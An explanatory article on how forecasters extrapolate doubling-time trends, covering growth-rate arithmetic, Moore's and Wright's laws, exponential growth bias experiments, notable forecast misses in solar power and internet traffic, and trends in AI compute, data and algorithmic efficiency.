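# How well forecasters extrapolate doubling-time trends in technology, including AI compute and data

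## What is a doubling time, and what can go wrong in extrapolating one?

A doubling time is how long a quantity takes to double when it grows at a constant rate. Engineers and economists use it to describe technologies that improve by a roughly steady percentage each year, such as computer chips, solar panels and, more recently, the computing power used for artificial intelligence. To extrapolate the trend, a forecaster assumes that the quantity will keep doubling at the same pace and counts the doublings forward. Investors, chipmakers and governments plan around these forecasts, so it matters how often they are right, whether forecasters err mostly in one direction, and why some trends stop.

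### Growth factors, doubling times and log scales

A quantity grows exponentially when every period multiplies it by the same number. That number, taken per year, is the growth factor. At 4x a year, 1 becomes 4, then 16, then 64. After t years at growth factor g, the quantity has grown g^t-fold; setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

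Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. For growth of 2.5x a year, ln 2.5 is about 0.916, so the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 0.916, or about 9 months. Growth of 3.3x a year gives about 7 months, and 4x gives exactly 6, because quadrupling is two doublings.

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Multiple after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 20.5 months | 8x |
| 2x | 12 months | 32x |
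| 2.5x | 9.1 months | 98x |
| 3.3x | 7.0 months | 391x |
| 4x | 6 months | 1,024x |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 3,125x |

On an ordinary graph, exponential growth looks flat for a long while and then nearly vertical. Forecasters therefore plot it on a log scale, where equal distances mean equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth then becomes a straight line, which forecasters extrapolate by extending it. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) expresses the falling cost of a technology at time t as the starting cost times e^(μt), so the logarithm of the cost changes by the same amount, μ, every year.

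### How errors compound

Over five years, a quantity with a 6-month doubling time doubles ten times and grows about 1,000-fold. With a 9-month doubling time, it doubles fewer than seven times and grows about 100-fold. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of nine months when it is actually six will underestimate the quantity by a factor of about ten after five years and about a hundred after ten.

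Epidemiologists face the same problem when they forecast infections. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that if a forecaster starts from the right present value, the error in the logarithm of the forecast equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast. In the example above, the two growth rates are 1.39 and 0.92 per year on the natural-log scale. They differ by 0.46, which over five years adds up to 2.3, the natural logarithm of ten. An error on the log scale therefore measures how badly the forecaster misjudged the growth rate, whatever the size of the numbers.

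Scoring forecasts by subtracting them from the outcome favours people who lean low. Suppose the true outcome is 100, one forecaster predicted 10 and another predicted 1,000. Both missed by a factor of ten, but the low forecast is off by 90 and the high one by 900. When Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on a log scale, the ranking of the models changed. The log scale penalised models more for missing the start of an upswing and less for missing the downturn after a peak. The researchers recommend using log-scale scores alongside ordinary ones, which seems right, since a hospital short of beds needs to know the absolute number. Ratios are better for judging whether someone understood a trend.

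The same mistake looks smaller when expressed as a date. If a threshold is 1,000 times today's level, a 6-month doubling time reaches it in five years and a 9-month one in seven and a half. A tenfold error in size here corresponds to an error of two and a half years in timing, so it matters which of the two a forecaster is reporting.

### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, made the best-known doubling forecast. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points covering 1959 to 1964. He was forecasting the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package more thinly, but beyond that number, defects ruin too many chips. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) wrote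 that the number was 50 and was doubling about every year. He called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain" but expected it to stay "nearly constant for at least ten years", which would take the number to 65,000 by 1975.

His forecast, extrapolated from only five data points, was close. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, the decade brought nine doublings instead of the ten he had forecast. Growth was therefore half the thousandfold increase he expected, and the doubling time was about 13 months instead of 12.

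In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, split the growth since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its sources and considered whether each could continue. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines a factor of about 32. Together those made 640, which left a factor of roughly 100 for what he called "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He saw no reason for the trends in chip area or line width to change, but he expected only one more factor of four from cleverness, because the latest memory designs already packed components almost as tightly as was practical. He concluded that the doubling time might lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

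The arithmetic supports him fairly well. Larger area and finer lines alone had produced a little over nine doublings in sixteen years, or one every 21 months. Overall growth had to slow because the largest of the three contributors was running out, though none had stopped. Over a decade, the change from doubling every year to doubling every two years cuts the forecast growth from about 1,000-fold to 32-fold.

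### The quantities in AI forecasts

AI forecasters extend similar trend lines for the inputs to AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists as compute, algorithmic techniques and data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, gives its growth for leading language models as 5x a year since 2020. Price-performance is computing speed per dollar of hardware. Algorithmic efficiency rises as better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Data for language models is measured in tokens, units of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

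Effective compute is the least intuitive of these. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain it with a simple case in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. If new methods halve the compute needed to reach the same performance each year, effective compute doubles every 12 months even if nobody buys another chip. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the doublings per year of the two add. If training compute doubles twice a year and algorithmic efficiency once, effective compute doubles three times a year, or every four months.

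The doubling time for AI chips depends on whether one counts the stock or the flow. The stock is all the chips installed at a given date, and the flow is the number added each quarter. A company that owns 100 chips and buys 100 more every year has a flat flow, but its stock doubles in the first year, grows by half in the second and by a third in the third. If the flow grows by a constant factor for long enough, the stock comes to grow by that factor too. If the flow's growth then slows, the stock's growth slows later. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. One would expect such a gap because sales grew much faster in 2023.

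Growth in sales is easy to confuse with growth in the installed total. An earlier Epoch AI page reported that total available AI computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, a doubling every 7 months, but according to the method note, that rate comes from a line through quarterly sales. The group's November 2026 figure of 2.5x a year, a doubling every 9 months, is also for quarterly sales, starting in 2024. The two rates differ because they cover different years, and neither is a growth rate of the installed total.

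The size of the stock of AI chips also depends on whether it includes chips that have been sold but aren't yet running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database measures chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. By its count, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but if installation takes three months, only about 16 million were running.

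### Wrong rate, wrong duration, wrong link

An extrapolation can fail because the forecaster has the wrong growth rate, because the rate holds for a longer or shorter time than the forecaster expected, or because the trend does not lead to the outcome people care about. These failures need separate checks, since a good record of avoiding one is little evidence that a forecaster will avoid the others.

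Estimates of doubling times are often quite uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate that better algorithms double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over five years, effective compute would grow about 18-fold at the slow end of that interval and about 10,000-fold at the fast end. Forecasts would still be uncertain even if the average rate were known exactly. In the model that Farmer and Lafond prefer, each year's random variation shifts the whole later path, so errors accumulate as the forecast lengthens.

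Misjudging how long a trend will last can cause as large an error as misjudging its rate. Someone who correctly measures a 6-month doubling time and expects it to hold for five more years will forecast 1,000-fold growth, but if the trend stops after three years, actual growth will be 64-fold. Forecasting a stop at three years when the trend continues for five produces an equally large error on a log scale. Many trends follow an S-curve, growing almost exponentially at first and then levelling off, and the early data alone may give little indication of where the ceiling is. Moore did better in 1975 because, in addition to the trend data, he knew how much empty space remained on a chip.

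The link from trend to outcome is the hardest of these to test. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) separates how much compute will exist from what it will enable AI to do, and calls the first question more tractable. Even the choice of measure can change the answer. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x. The corresponding doubling times are about 9 months and 5 months. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what AI can do, where people deploy it and how society changes as a result. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A forecaster who is right about capability could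 therefore still be decades wrong about jobs.

A forecast's published error range can omit most of the uncertainty, as one AI forecast shows. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tracked the 50% time horizon of AI models, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend to tasks that take a person a month of working hours gave a central date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only the faster 2024–2025 trend would bring the date forward to about 2027. The 80% interval accounts for noise in the tasks, the models and the fitting, but not for future changes in the trend or for differences between the test tasks and real work, which rarely comes with automatic scoring and often involves other people. Kwa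 and colleagues say that those two omissions account for most of their uncertainty.

### Three ways of making the forecast

Moore's two papers illustrate two of the main forecasting methods. In 1965 he used statistical extrapolation, fitting a trend to past data and extending it. In 1975 he built a model from inputs, forecasting each one separately and combining the results. AI forecasters use this second method when they multiply expected spending by expected price-performance to estimate future compute. It can let them predict a slowdown before it appears in the total, provided they have identified the right inputs and judged their limits correctly.

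The remaining method is judgement, which means asking people what they expect through expert surveys, forecasting tournaments or prediction markets. Farmer and Lafond note that experts may copy one another or have a stake in the answer, and that their accuracy is very hard to assess, whereas anyone can test a statistical rule on old data. They would still use expert judgement and statistical rules side by side. Judgement also enters the other methods. Moore, for example, had no data series for how much chips could still gain from cleverer design, and his factor of four was an engineer's estimate.

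## Do people underestimate exponential growth?

When forecasters rely on judgement instead of a fitted line, their accuracy depends partly on how well they can project growth in their heads. In experiments since the 1970s, most people have guessed far too low, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. The record of real technology forecasts is more mixed. Some of the best-known wrong forecasts were much too low, and others were much too high.

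### Guessing from numbers and graphs

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution for five successive years, either as a graph or as the numbers 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Participants then guessed, without calculating, where the index would stand five years later. The index grew about 2.7-fold each year, doubling in just over eight months, so the correct answer was about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir report in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (2022) that 90% of the guesses were below half the correct value and two-thirds were below a tenth of it. A guess of 2,000 would have been more than 13 times the last number shown, but still too low by a factor of 11.

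Wagenaar and Sagaria fitted a simple model to the guesses. Timmers and Wagenaar summarise it in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If a series multiplies by e^b each year, people extend it as though it multiplied by α × e^(βb), where β is the share of the growth exponent people take into account and α reflects a general willingness to write down large numbers. For most people, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. For the pollution index, b is 1, so with α at 1, someone looking at the numbers would multiply by 1.22 each year and arrive at about 400, while someone looking at the graph would arrive at about 180.

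Wagenaar and Timmers conclude in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* that people use the correct rule with too small a growth factor. When asked for a separate guess for each year, people applied roughly the same multiplier at every step. Researchers often describe the bias instead as mistaking a curve for a straight line. A single guess can't show which description is right, because adding the pollution index's last yearly increase, 93, five more times gives 613, which is not far from what the model predicts.

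Wagenaar and Timmers found that people underestimated growth more when they saw more data points. They gave 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw three numbers gave answers roughly three times as high as those who saw seven, although everyone's answers were still far too low. For the slowest-growing series, the fitted answers were about 780 with three numbers and 320 with seven, while the correct answer was about 8,100. The researchers had predicted this because they thought people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when the numbers are closer together in time. If they are right, a technology's growth could look slower in quarterly data than in annual data.

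People extrapolate falling series much better than rising ones. Timmers and Wagenaar asked 35 students to extend series that shrank by a constant factor, and the best quarter got the answers about right. The median student took 54% to 65% of the exponent into account, depending on the size of the starting number. The fitted values for series starting near 25,000 imply that the median student would expect a quantity that halves every year to fall 14-fold over five years, when it would actually fall 32-fold. If the quantity doubled every year instead, someone who took 20% of the exponent into account (β = 0.20, α = 1) would expect it to grow 2-fold over five years, when it would actually grow 32-fold.

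The likely reason is that a falling series has already made most of its drop and cannot go below zero, whereas a rising one still has nearly all of its growth ahead. This could matter for technology, where costs fall while quantities rise. For example, people would probably predict the price of a solar panel better than the number of panels the world will install.

Underestimation seems to be specific to exponential growth. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy, as real data usually are.

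### Debt and savings

Compound interest is the most familiar exponential process, and mistakes about it cost people money. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that people underestimate a loan's interest rate when they infer it from the other terms, and also underestimate the future value of an investment. Households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less, even after the economists controlled for many other household characteristics.

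The study's data came from surveys that asked what it would cost to repay a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. If a respondent says $1,200, the annual rate is about 35% rather than 20%, because the borrower repays part of the debt every month and so owes much less than $1,000 on average. Answering 20% has as much to do with overlooking the shrinking debt as with misjudging compound growth. The study is therefore good evidence that people who make such errors also tend to make worse financial choices, but weaker evidence about how people extrapolate trends.

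People also don't realise how badly they do. In a laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff (2016, *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence*) found that participants were too confident both in their answers to questions about exponential growth and in their ability to answer them with a spreadsheet. Levy and Tasoff suggest that this is why people don't pay for help with such calculations.

### The pandemic experiments

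In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). Participants' estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 46%. The study tested beliefs about the recent past, so this is not quite a forecasting error. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, which the researchers attributed to Donald Trump's remarks playing down the virus. If so, the answers partly reflected what people had heard about the epidemic, not only how they handle numbers.

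Lammers and colleagues then tried two corrections. In one experiment, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Their estimates curved upwards more, though still not enough. The comparison group did not learn the doubling time, so some of the improvement may have come from that fact rather than from the warning about steady growth.

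The test of the other correction was cleaner, because everyone knew the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time. Half of the participants estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead directly. The rest estimated it in five three-day steps, each a single doubling, and their final estimates were 2.7 times as high as those of the first group. In both experiments, participants who received the correction were also more supportive of social distancing.

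Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether the wording of the question matters. They gave 459 Swiss students, none of them in science or engineering, an imaginary epidemic starting with 974 cases. To describe the same growth rate, they told some students that cases grow by 26% a day and others that cases double every three days. Some students had to say how many cases there would be after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach one million.

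| What the students read | What they had to estimate | Correct answer | Median answer | Share underestimating growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| Grows 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

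Stating the growth as a doubling time raised the median estimate 17-fold, from 15,000 cases to 256,000. These medians correspond to growth of about 9.5% and 20% a day, instead of 26%. The doubling time probably helped because doublings are easy to count. Thirty days contain ten doublings, which make roughly a thousandfold increase, but few people can multiply by 1.26 thirty times in their heads.

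Asking for a date helped even more. This is partly because an error in the growth rate always looks smaller when expressed as time, but that can't be the whole explanation. If students had 9.5% daily growth in mind, they should have said it would take 76 days to reach a million cases. Their median answer was 30 days.

The bias also depended on the speed of growth. When Schonger and Sele described a slower epidemic that doubled every eight days, the median estimate was 15,000 cases after a month, slightly above the correct 13,000. Given the doubling time and only about four doublings to count, most students did not underestimate growth.

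Researchers disagree about how much teaching people about the bias helps. Lammers and colleagues note that earlier studies found the bias very resistant to instruction, and suggest that their own participants were more receptive because the virus threatened them personally. Schonger and Sele report that some studies found a partial improvement from teaching and others almost none. In their own sample, students who knew about the bias still drastically underestimated growth. Changing how a question is asked, or breaking it into steps, seems more reliable than warning people about the bias.

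### What if the forecaster doubts the trend?

In most of these experiments, the experimenter specifies a constant growth rate. Timmers and Wagenaar asked for predictions "if nothing will stop this decreasing trend", and Wagenaar and Timmers asked what would happen "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". There is therefore one correct answer, and a lower one is a mistake. Someone forecasting a technology has no such guarantee. As Teichman and Zamir point out, exponential growth in a closed system eventually stops or turns into an S-curve. A forecaster who predicts less than the trend implies may understand compounding but expect the growth to slow.

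People without exponential growth bias can still forecast badly if they assume that a doubling time will stay constant. The United States had recorded about 200,000 COVID-19 cases by the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the total would have reached 6.4 million fifteen days later. The recorded total in mid-April, after weeks of lockdowns, was a little over 600,000, so that forecast would have been about ten times too high.

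The participants in the laboratory may also have expected growth to slow, whatever the instructions said. That is a reasonable habit from everyday life, and it probably accounts for some of the low guesses. But it doesn't explain why the Swiss students gave such different answers when the same question was worded differently. Someone who doubts that an epidemic will keep growing by 26% a day has just as much reason to doubt that it will keep doubling every three days. The effect of the wording suggests that much of the error in these experiments comes from failing to work out what constant growth implies.

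Professional forecasters have less excuse for that failure, since they can use a spreadsheet or extend a straight line on a log scale. It is harder for them to decide which growth rate to use and how long to assume it will last, and the experiments offer little evidence about either decision.

### Forecasts that were too low: solar power

Solar power is the best-known case of experts underestimating a technology for years. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, publishes long-range scenarios every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. Metayer, Breyer and Fell (2015) compared past editions with what happened and noted that the 2010 edition projected 180 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide in 2024. The world passed that figure in January 2015 and had nearly 1,900 gigawatts by the end of 2024, about ten times the projection.

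The world had roughly 23 gigawatts of solar panels at the end of 2009. To reach the 180 gigawatts the IEA projected for 2024, capacity would have had to grow by about 15% a year, doubling every five years. It actually grew by about 34% a year, doubling every 28 months. In the decade before the projection, it had grown by nearly 40% a year. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of close to 3,000 gigawatts for 2024, about one and a half times the actual figure. Growth did slow, as the IEA expected, but only slightly.

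Later editions started from the larger number of panels installed by then, but many of them projected roughly level yearly installations from then on. If yearly installations stay level, total capacity grows linearly, so these scenarios in effect assumed that exponential growth was about to end. Each time, installations kept rising and the next edition started higher.

The IEA defends its scenarios as descriptions of what would happen under policies that governments have adopted or announced, not as forecasts. Such scenarios will come out low whenever governments keep adding support. This is a fair description of the method, but a less convincing excuse for readers who used the scenarios as forecasts, since after several revisions in the same direction they could have allowed for the next one.

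The IEA has also revised a forecast downwards. In *Renewables 2025*, a shorter-range forecast, it cut about 5% from its estimate of how much renewable capacity the world would add by 2030, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China.

Cost forecasts show a similar pattern. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The forecasts came from experts and from simple statistical models, which extend the past fall in cost either over time or as production grows. The models' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and their ranges contained the actual costs much more often. But nearly all the forecasts, from experts and models alike, underestimated how much costs would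 fall.

Exponential growth bias cannot explain the models' error, because the models only extend a fitted line. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, as widespread policies and market forces sped up progress. That change would have led to errors in the experts' forecasts too, however well they understood compounding. Bias in human judgement could therefore explain only the amount by which the experts' error exceeded the models'. The experts' overly narrow ranges also suggest overconfidence.

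### Forecasts that were too high: internet traffic and computers' electricity

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies and their investors widely believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the figure in *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998). At that rate, traffic would grow more than twelvefold each year.

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, checked the popular claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days against what they could find out about actual networks. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), they concluded that traffic was roughly doubling every year. Odlyzko found in *Internet traffic growth* (2003) that it had kept to about that pace since. Over three years, traffic grows about 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days and 8-fold if it doubles every year, so anyone who planned a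 network that far ahead on the popular figure would have expected about 250 times too much traffic.

The figure had some basis. Odlyzko found that traffic had doubled every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, when the web was first reaching the general public, but people kept quoting that rate after it had ended. The forecasters understood well enough what a short doubling time implies but were wrong about how fast traffic was growing at the time.

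Peter Huber and Mark Mills made a similar mistake about electricity. In a 1999 *Forbes* article, *Dig more coal—the PCs are coming*, they wrote that it was reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half of America's electricity within a decade. Mills estimated that all computing used about 13% at the time. In *Electricity used by office equipment and network equipment in the US*, Kawamoto, Koomey and colleagues (2002) instead counted the machines and multiplied by the power each type used. They estimated the share at 2% for 1999, or 3% including telecommunications equipment and electronics manufacturing.

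The forecast for the following decade, that computers would use half of US electricity, was also far too high. Koomey later estimated that data centres used about 2% in 2010. Estimates for all other digital equipment are less certain, but if the whole digital economy used 5%, the forecast was ten times too high. A share anywhere near half is implausible because total US electricity use grew by less than 10% from 1999 to 2009. For computers to reach half, all other uses combined would have had to shrink by more than a third.

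Much of this error came from the starting share. Going from 13% to 50% in ten years is a little less than fourfold growth, and the same growth from 3% gives about 12%. With the right starting share, Huber and Mills's forecast would still have been too high, but by a factor of about two instead of ten.

### Perception, caution or a wrong starting rate?

These cases are famous because the errors were large, so they can't show how often forecasters guess too high or too low. They do show that exponential growth bias doesn't explain all bad technology forecasts, because the bias makes people guess too low and two of the best-known failed forecasts were much too high.

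A wrong estimate of current conditions is the easiest cause of forecast error to check, because putting the correct number into the old forecast shows whether the error goes away. This correction removes almost all of the error for internet traffic and most of it for computers' electricity use. A wrong starting estimate doesn't explain the error for solar power, because the IEA knew roughly how many panels the world had and how fast the number had been growing, but chose a much lower growth rate for the future.

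The reason is less clear. A computer did the compounding, so it seems unlikely that the modellers simply failed to grasp exponential growth, though they might have found the results of a faster rate too strange to believe. The agency may have been cautious because it expected more blame for predicting a boom that never came than for repeatedly forecasting too little growth. Its rule of counting only existing and announced policies would also have kept the forecasts low, whatever its staff believed. Rerunning the 2010 model with the policies governments later adopted would show how much that rule mattered. If the result were still far below 1,900 gigawatts, the model's assumptions about costs or about how fast the industry could grow would be at fault.

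To test whether caution explains an organisation's low forecasts, researchers can compare its published numbers with anonymous predictions from its staff, who are rewarded for accuracy. If the staff's predictions are higher and closer to the outcome, the organisation is holding its published numbers down. If they are equally low, the staff believe the published numbers.

The experiments suggest a way to test whether experts misperceive exponential growth. One could ask half of a group how large a quantity will be in ten years, and the other half when it will reach a given size, as Schonger and Sele did with their students. Experts who only doubt that a trend will last should give consistent answers to the two questions, while experts who misjudge compounding should be much more conservative about the size than about the date. One could also ask each expert for the current growth rate and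 how long they expect it to continue. If an expert's forecast is lower than those two answers imply, the expert has compounded incorrectly. If it matches them, any error must be in the rate or the expected duration.

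## How accurate is simple statistical extrapolation?

Researchers tested statistical rules on the past costs of dozens of technologies. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. The researchers also found a way to calculate the likely error in advance.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers have stretched the name "Moore's law" from components on a chip to any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time:

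cost = B × e^(μt)

B is the starting cost, and μ, the yearly change in its logarithm, is negative if the technology is improving. With μ at −0.10, the cost falls by 9.5% a year and halves every seven years. In this formula, the cost depends only on the date, not on how much anyone produces or spends on research.

Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying the cost of building airplanes. In Wright's law, cost falls as a power of cumulative production, x, which is the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

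cost = B × x^(−w)

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so if w is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The usual explanation is that producers learn by doing, but the formula would also hold if something else linked cost to production. Solar panels are the standard modern example, and Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20% every time global capacity doubled* plots their price against total installed capacity.

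*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) calls the two laws "not necessarily incompatible", and Devendra Sahal had shown why in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as e^(gt), every doubling takes the same number of years, so a cost that falls by a fixed percentage per doubling also falls by a fixed percentage per year. Both laws then hold, with w equal to −μ/g.

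Solar panels fit this closely. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated that the logarithm of the price fell by 0.121 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318, which means production doubled every 26 months. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.381. Estimating w directly from prices and production gave 0.380, or a 23% fall in price per doubling of production. A forecaster who expects production to keep growing at its old pace will therefore get almost the same answer from either law.

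### Six formulas on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran the first large comparison of these rules in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, in series of 10 to 39 years. They used every series they could find that had no missing years and whose unit, such as a kilogram or a kilowatt-hour, served the same function throughout.

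They then hindcast each technology's costs. From each possible starting year, they fitted a formula to all the earlier data, forecast every later year on record, and took the difference between the logarithms of the actual and forecast costs. They did this for Moore's law, Wright's law and four other formulas. One of the four made cost depend on the current year's production instead of the cumulative total, to represent economies of scale. Another was Wright's law with a one-year lag, and the other two each combined a pair of simpler rules.

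Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The economies-of-scale formula did worse over short horizons. William Nordhaus's combination of Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on new data that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the ranking. With so few data points per technology, an extra parameter mostly helps a formula fit noise.

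The differences between the laws were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies, such as beer and computer memory. Wright's law also had an advantage in the hindcasts that a real forecaster would lack, because the level of production was already known. To forecast the cost in 2035 with Wright's law, a forecaster must first forecast production up to 2035.

In Nagy and colleagues' summary, the square root of the logarithmic error (base 10) starts at roughly 0.17 and rises by about 0.025 a year. One year ahead, the typical error is therefore 0.195 squared, or 0.038, which is a miss of about 9%. The typical miss grows to a factor of 1.5 at ten years and 2.8 at twenty, so the 0.025 does not mean that forecasts get 2.5% worse each year.

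### A random walk with drift

In these tests, the forecaster drew a straight line through past costs on a log scale and extended it into the future. If the latest cost is not on the line, even the first forecast can be wrong. Solar costs, for example, had risen above trend by 2009, so the line implied a sudden drop the following year. Farmer and Lafond started the forecast from the latest cost instead, and found that this made forecasts more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

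Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift μ, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost. The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, K, is the technology's volatility. If a year of unusually expensive silicon raises the cost of solar panels, the model's forecasts continue from that higher level instead of returning to the old trend line.

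The forecaster estimates drift as the average of the last m yearly changes, and volatility as their standard deviation. The drift depends only on the first and last values in the period. If a product's cost falls from $100 to $60 in five years, the drift is ln(0.6)/5, or −0.102. Continuing at that rate for another ten years gives a central forecast of about $22.

The error of a forecast τ years ahead has two causes. There will be τ new shocks that nobody can predict. If they are independent, their variances add up, to K² × τ. The forecaster also has the wrong drift, because an average of m noisy changes differs from the true rate by an amount with variance K²/m. That mistake enters the forecast once for every year ahead, so it grows in proportion to τ and its variance in proportion to τ². Adding the two gives the formula:

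error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

| Years ahead (τ) | From future shocks (τ) | From the uncertain rate, 5 years of data (τ²/5) | From the uncertain rate, 33 years of data (τ²/33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 3 |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 12 |

Future shocks and uncertainty about the growth rate contribute equally to the error variance when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. In longer forecasts, most of the error comes from not knowing the growth rate. A forecast 20 years ahead from five years of data has five times the error variance that shocks alone would produce. A longer history could remove most of the excess.

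The formula assumes that the volatility, K, is known, but in practice forecasters must estimate it from the same few data points. If those points come from an unusually calm period, they will underestimate K. With five yearly changes, having to estimate K doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated volatility. The errors also follow a Student t distribution, so large misses are more common than under a normal distribution.

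### Shocks that carry over

In real data, a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and part of it comes from how people record costs. The figure for a year is usually an average over twelve months, so a price jump in November barely affects that year's average and shows up mostly in the next. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each shock carry over into the following year. Shocks then cancel less often, and the error variance becomes:

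K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]

When the history is long and the horizon is distant, this is close to the simple formula multiplied by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). With θ at 0.63, the value they chose, the multiplier is 1.9, which makes the range of likely outcomes nearly 40% wider on a log scale.

Most series are too short to estimate θ separately for each technology, so Farmer and Lafond used a single value for all of them. The individual estimates averaged 0.25, but with that value the model predicted errors that were too small. They needed 0.63 to match the hindcasts' actual errors. The gap suggests that something besides carry-over was adding to the errors, perhaps small changes in the drift. They think a model with one θ for all technologies is probably wrong in detail.

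### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each of the other 53, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from every possible starting year, using only the previous five yearly changes. Such a short window makes for poor forecasts, but it let them make 6,391. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could pool errors across technologies as different as milk and transistors. Many of the forecasts overlapped, so their errors tended to be correlated. To allow for this, they simulated thousands of data sets that followed the model and checked whether the real errors resembled the simulated ones.

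Errors grew with the horizon roughly as τ + τ²/m implies, and their distribution was close to the predicted one. Without carry-over, the model predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Because θ was chosen to give errors of the right size, the match in size is not independent evidence for the model. The match in growth is more persuasive, because changing θ moves the whole error curve up or down but has little effect on its shape.

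Forecasts improved as they used more history, up to 16 years, the longest window for which enough of the series had data. For these technologies, at least, the older data were still informative. If growth rates changed often, adding older data would eventually make the forecasts worse.

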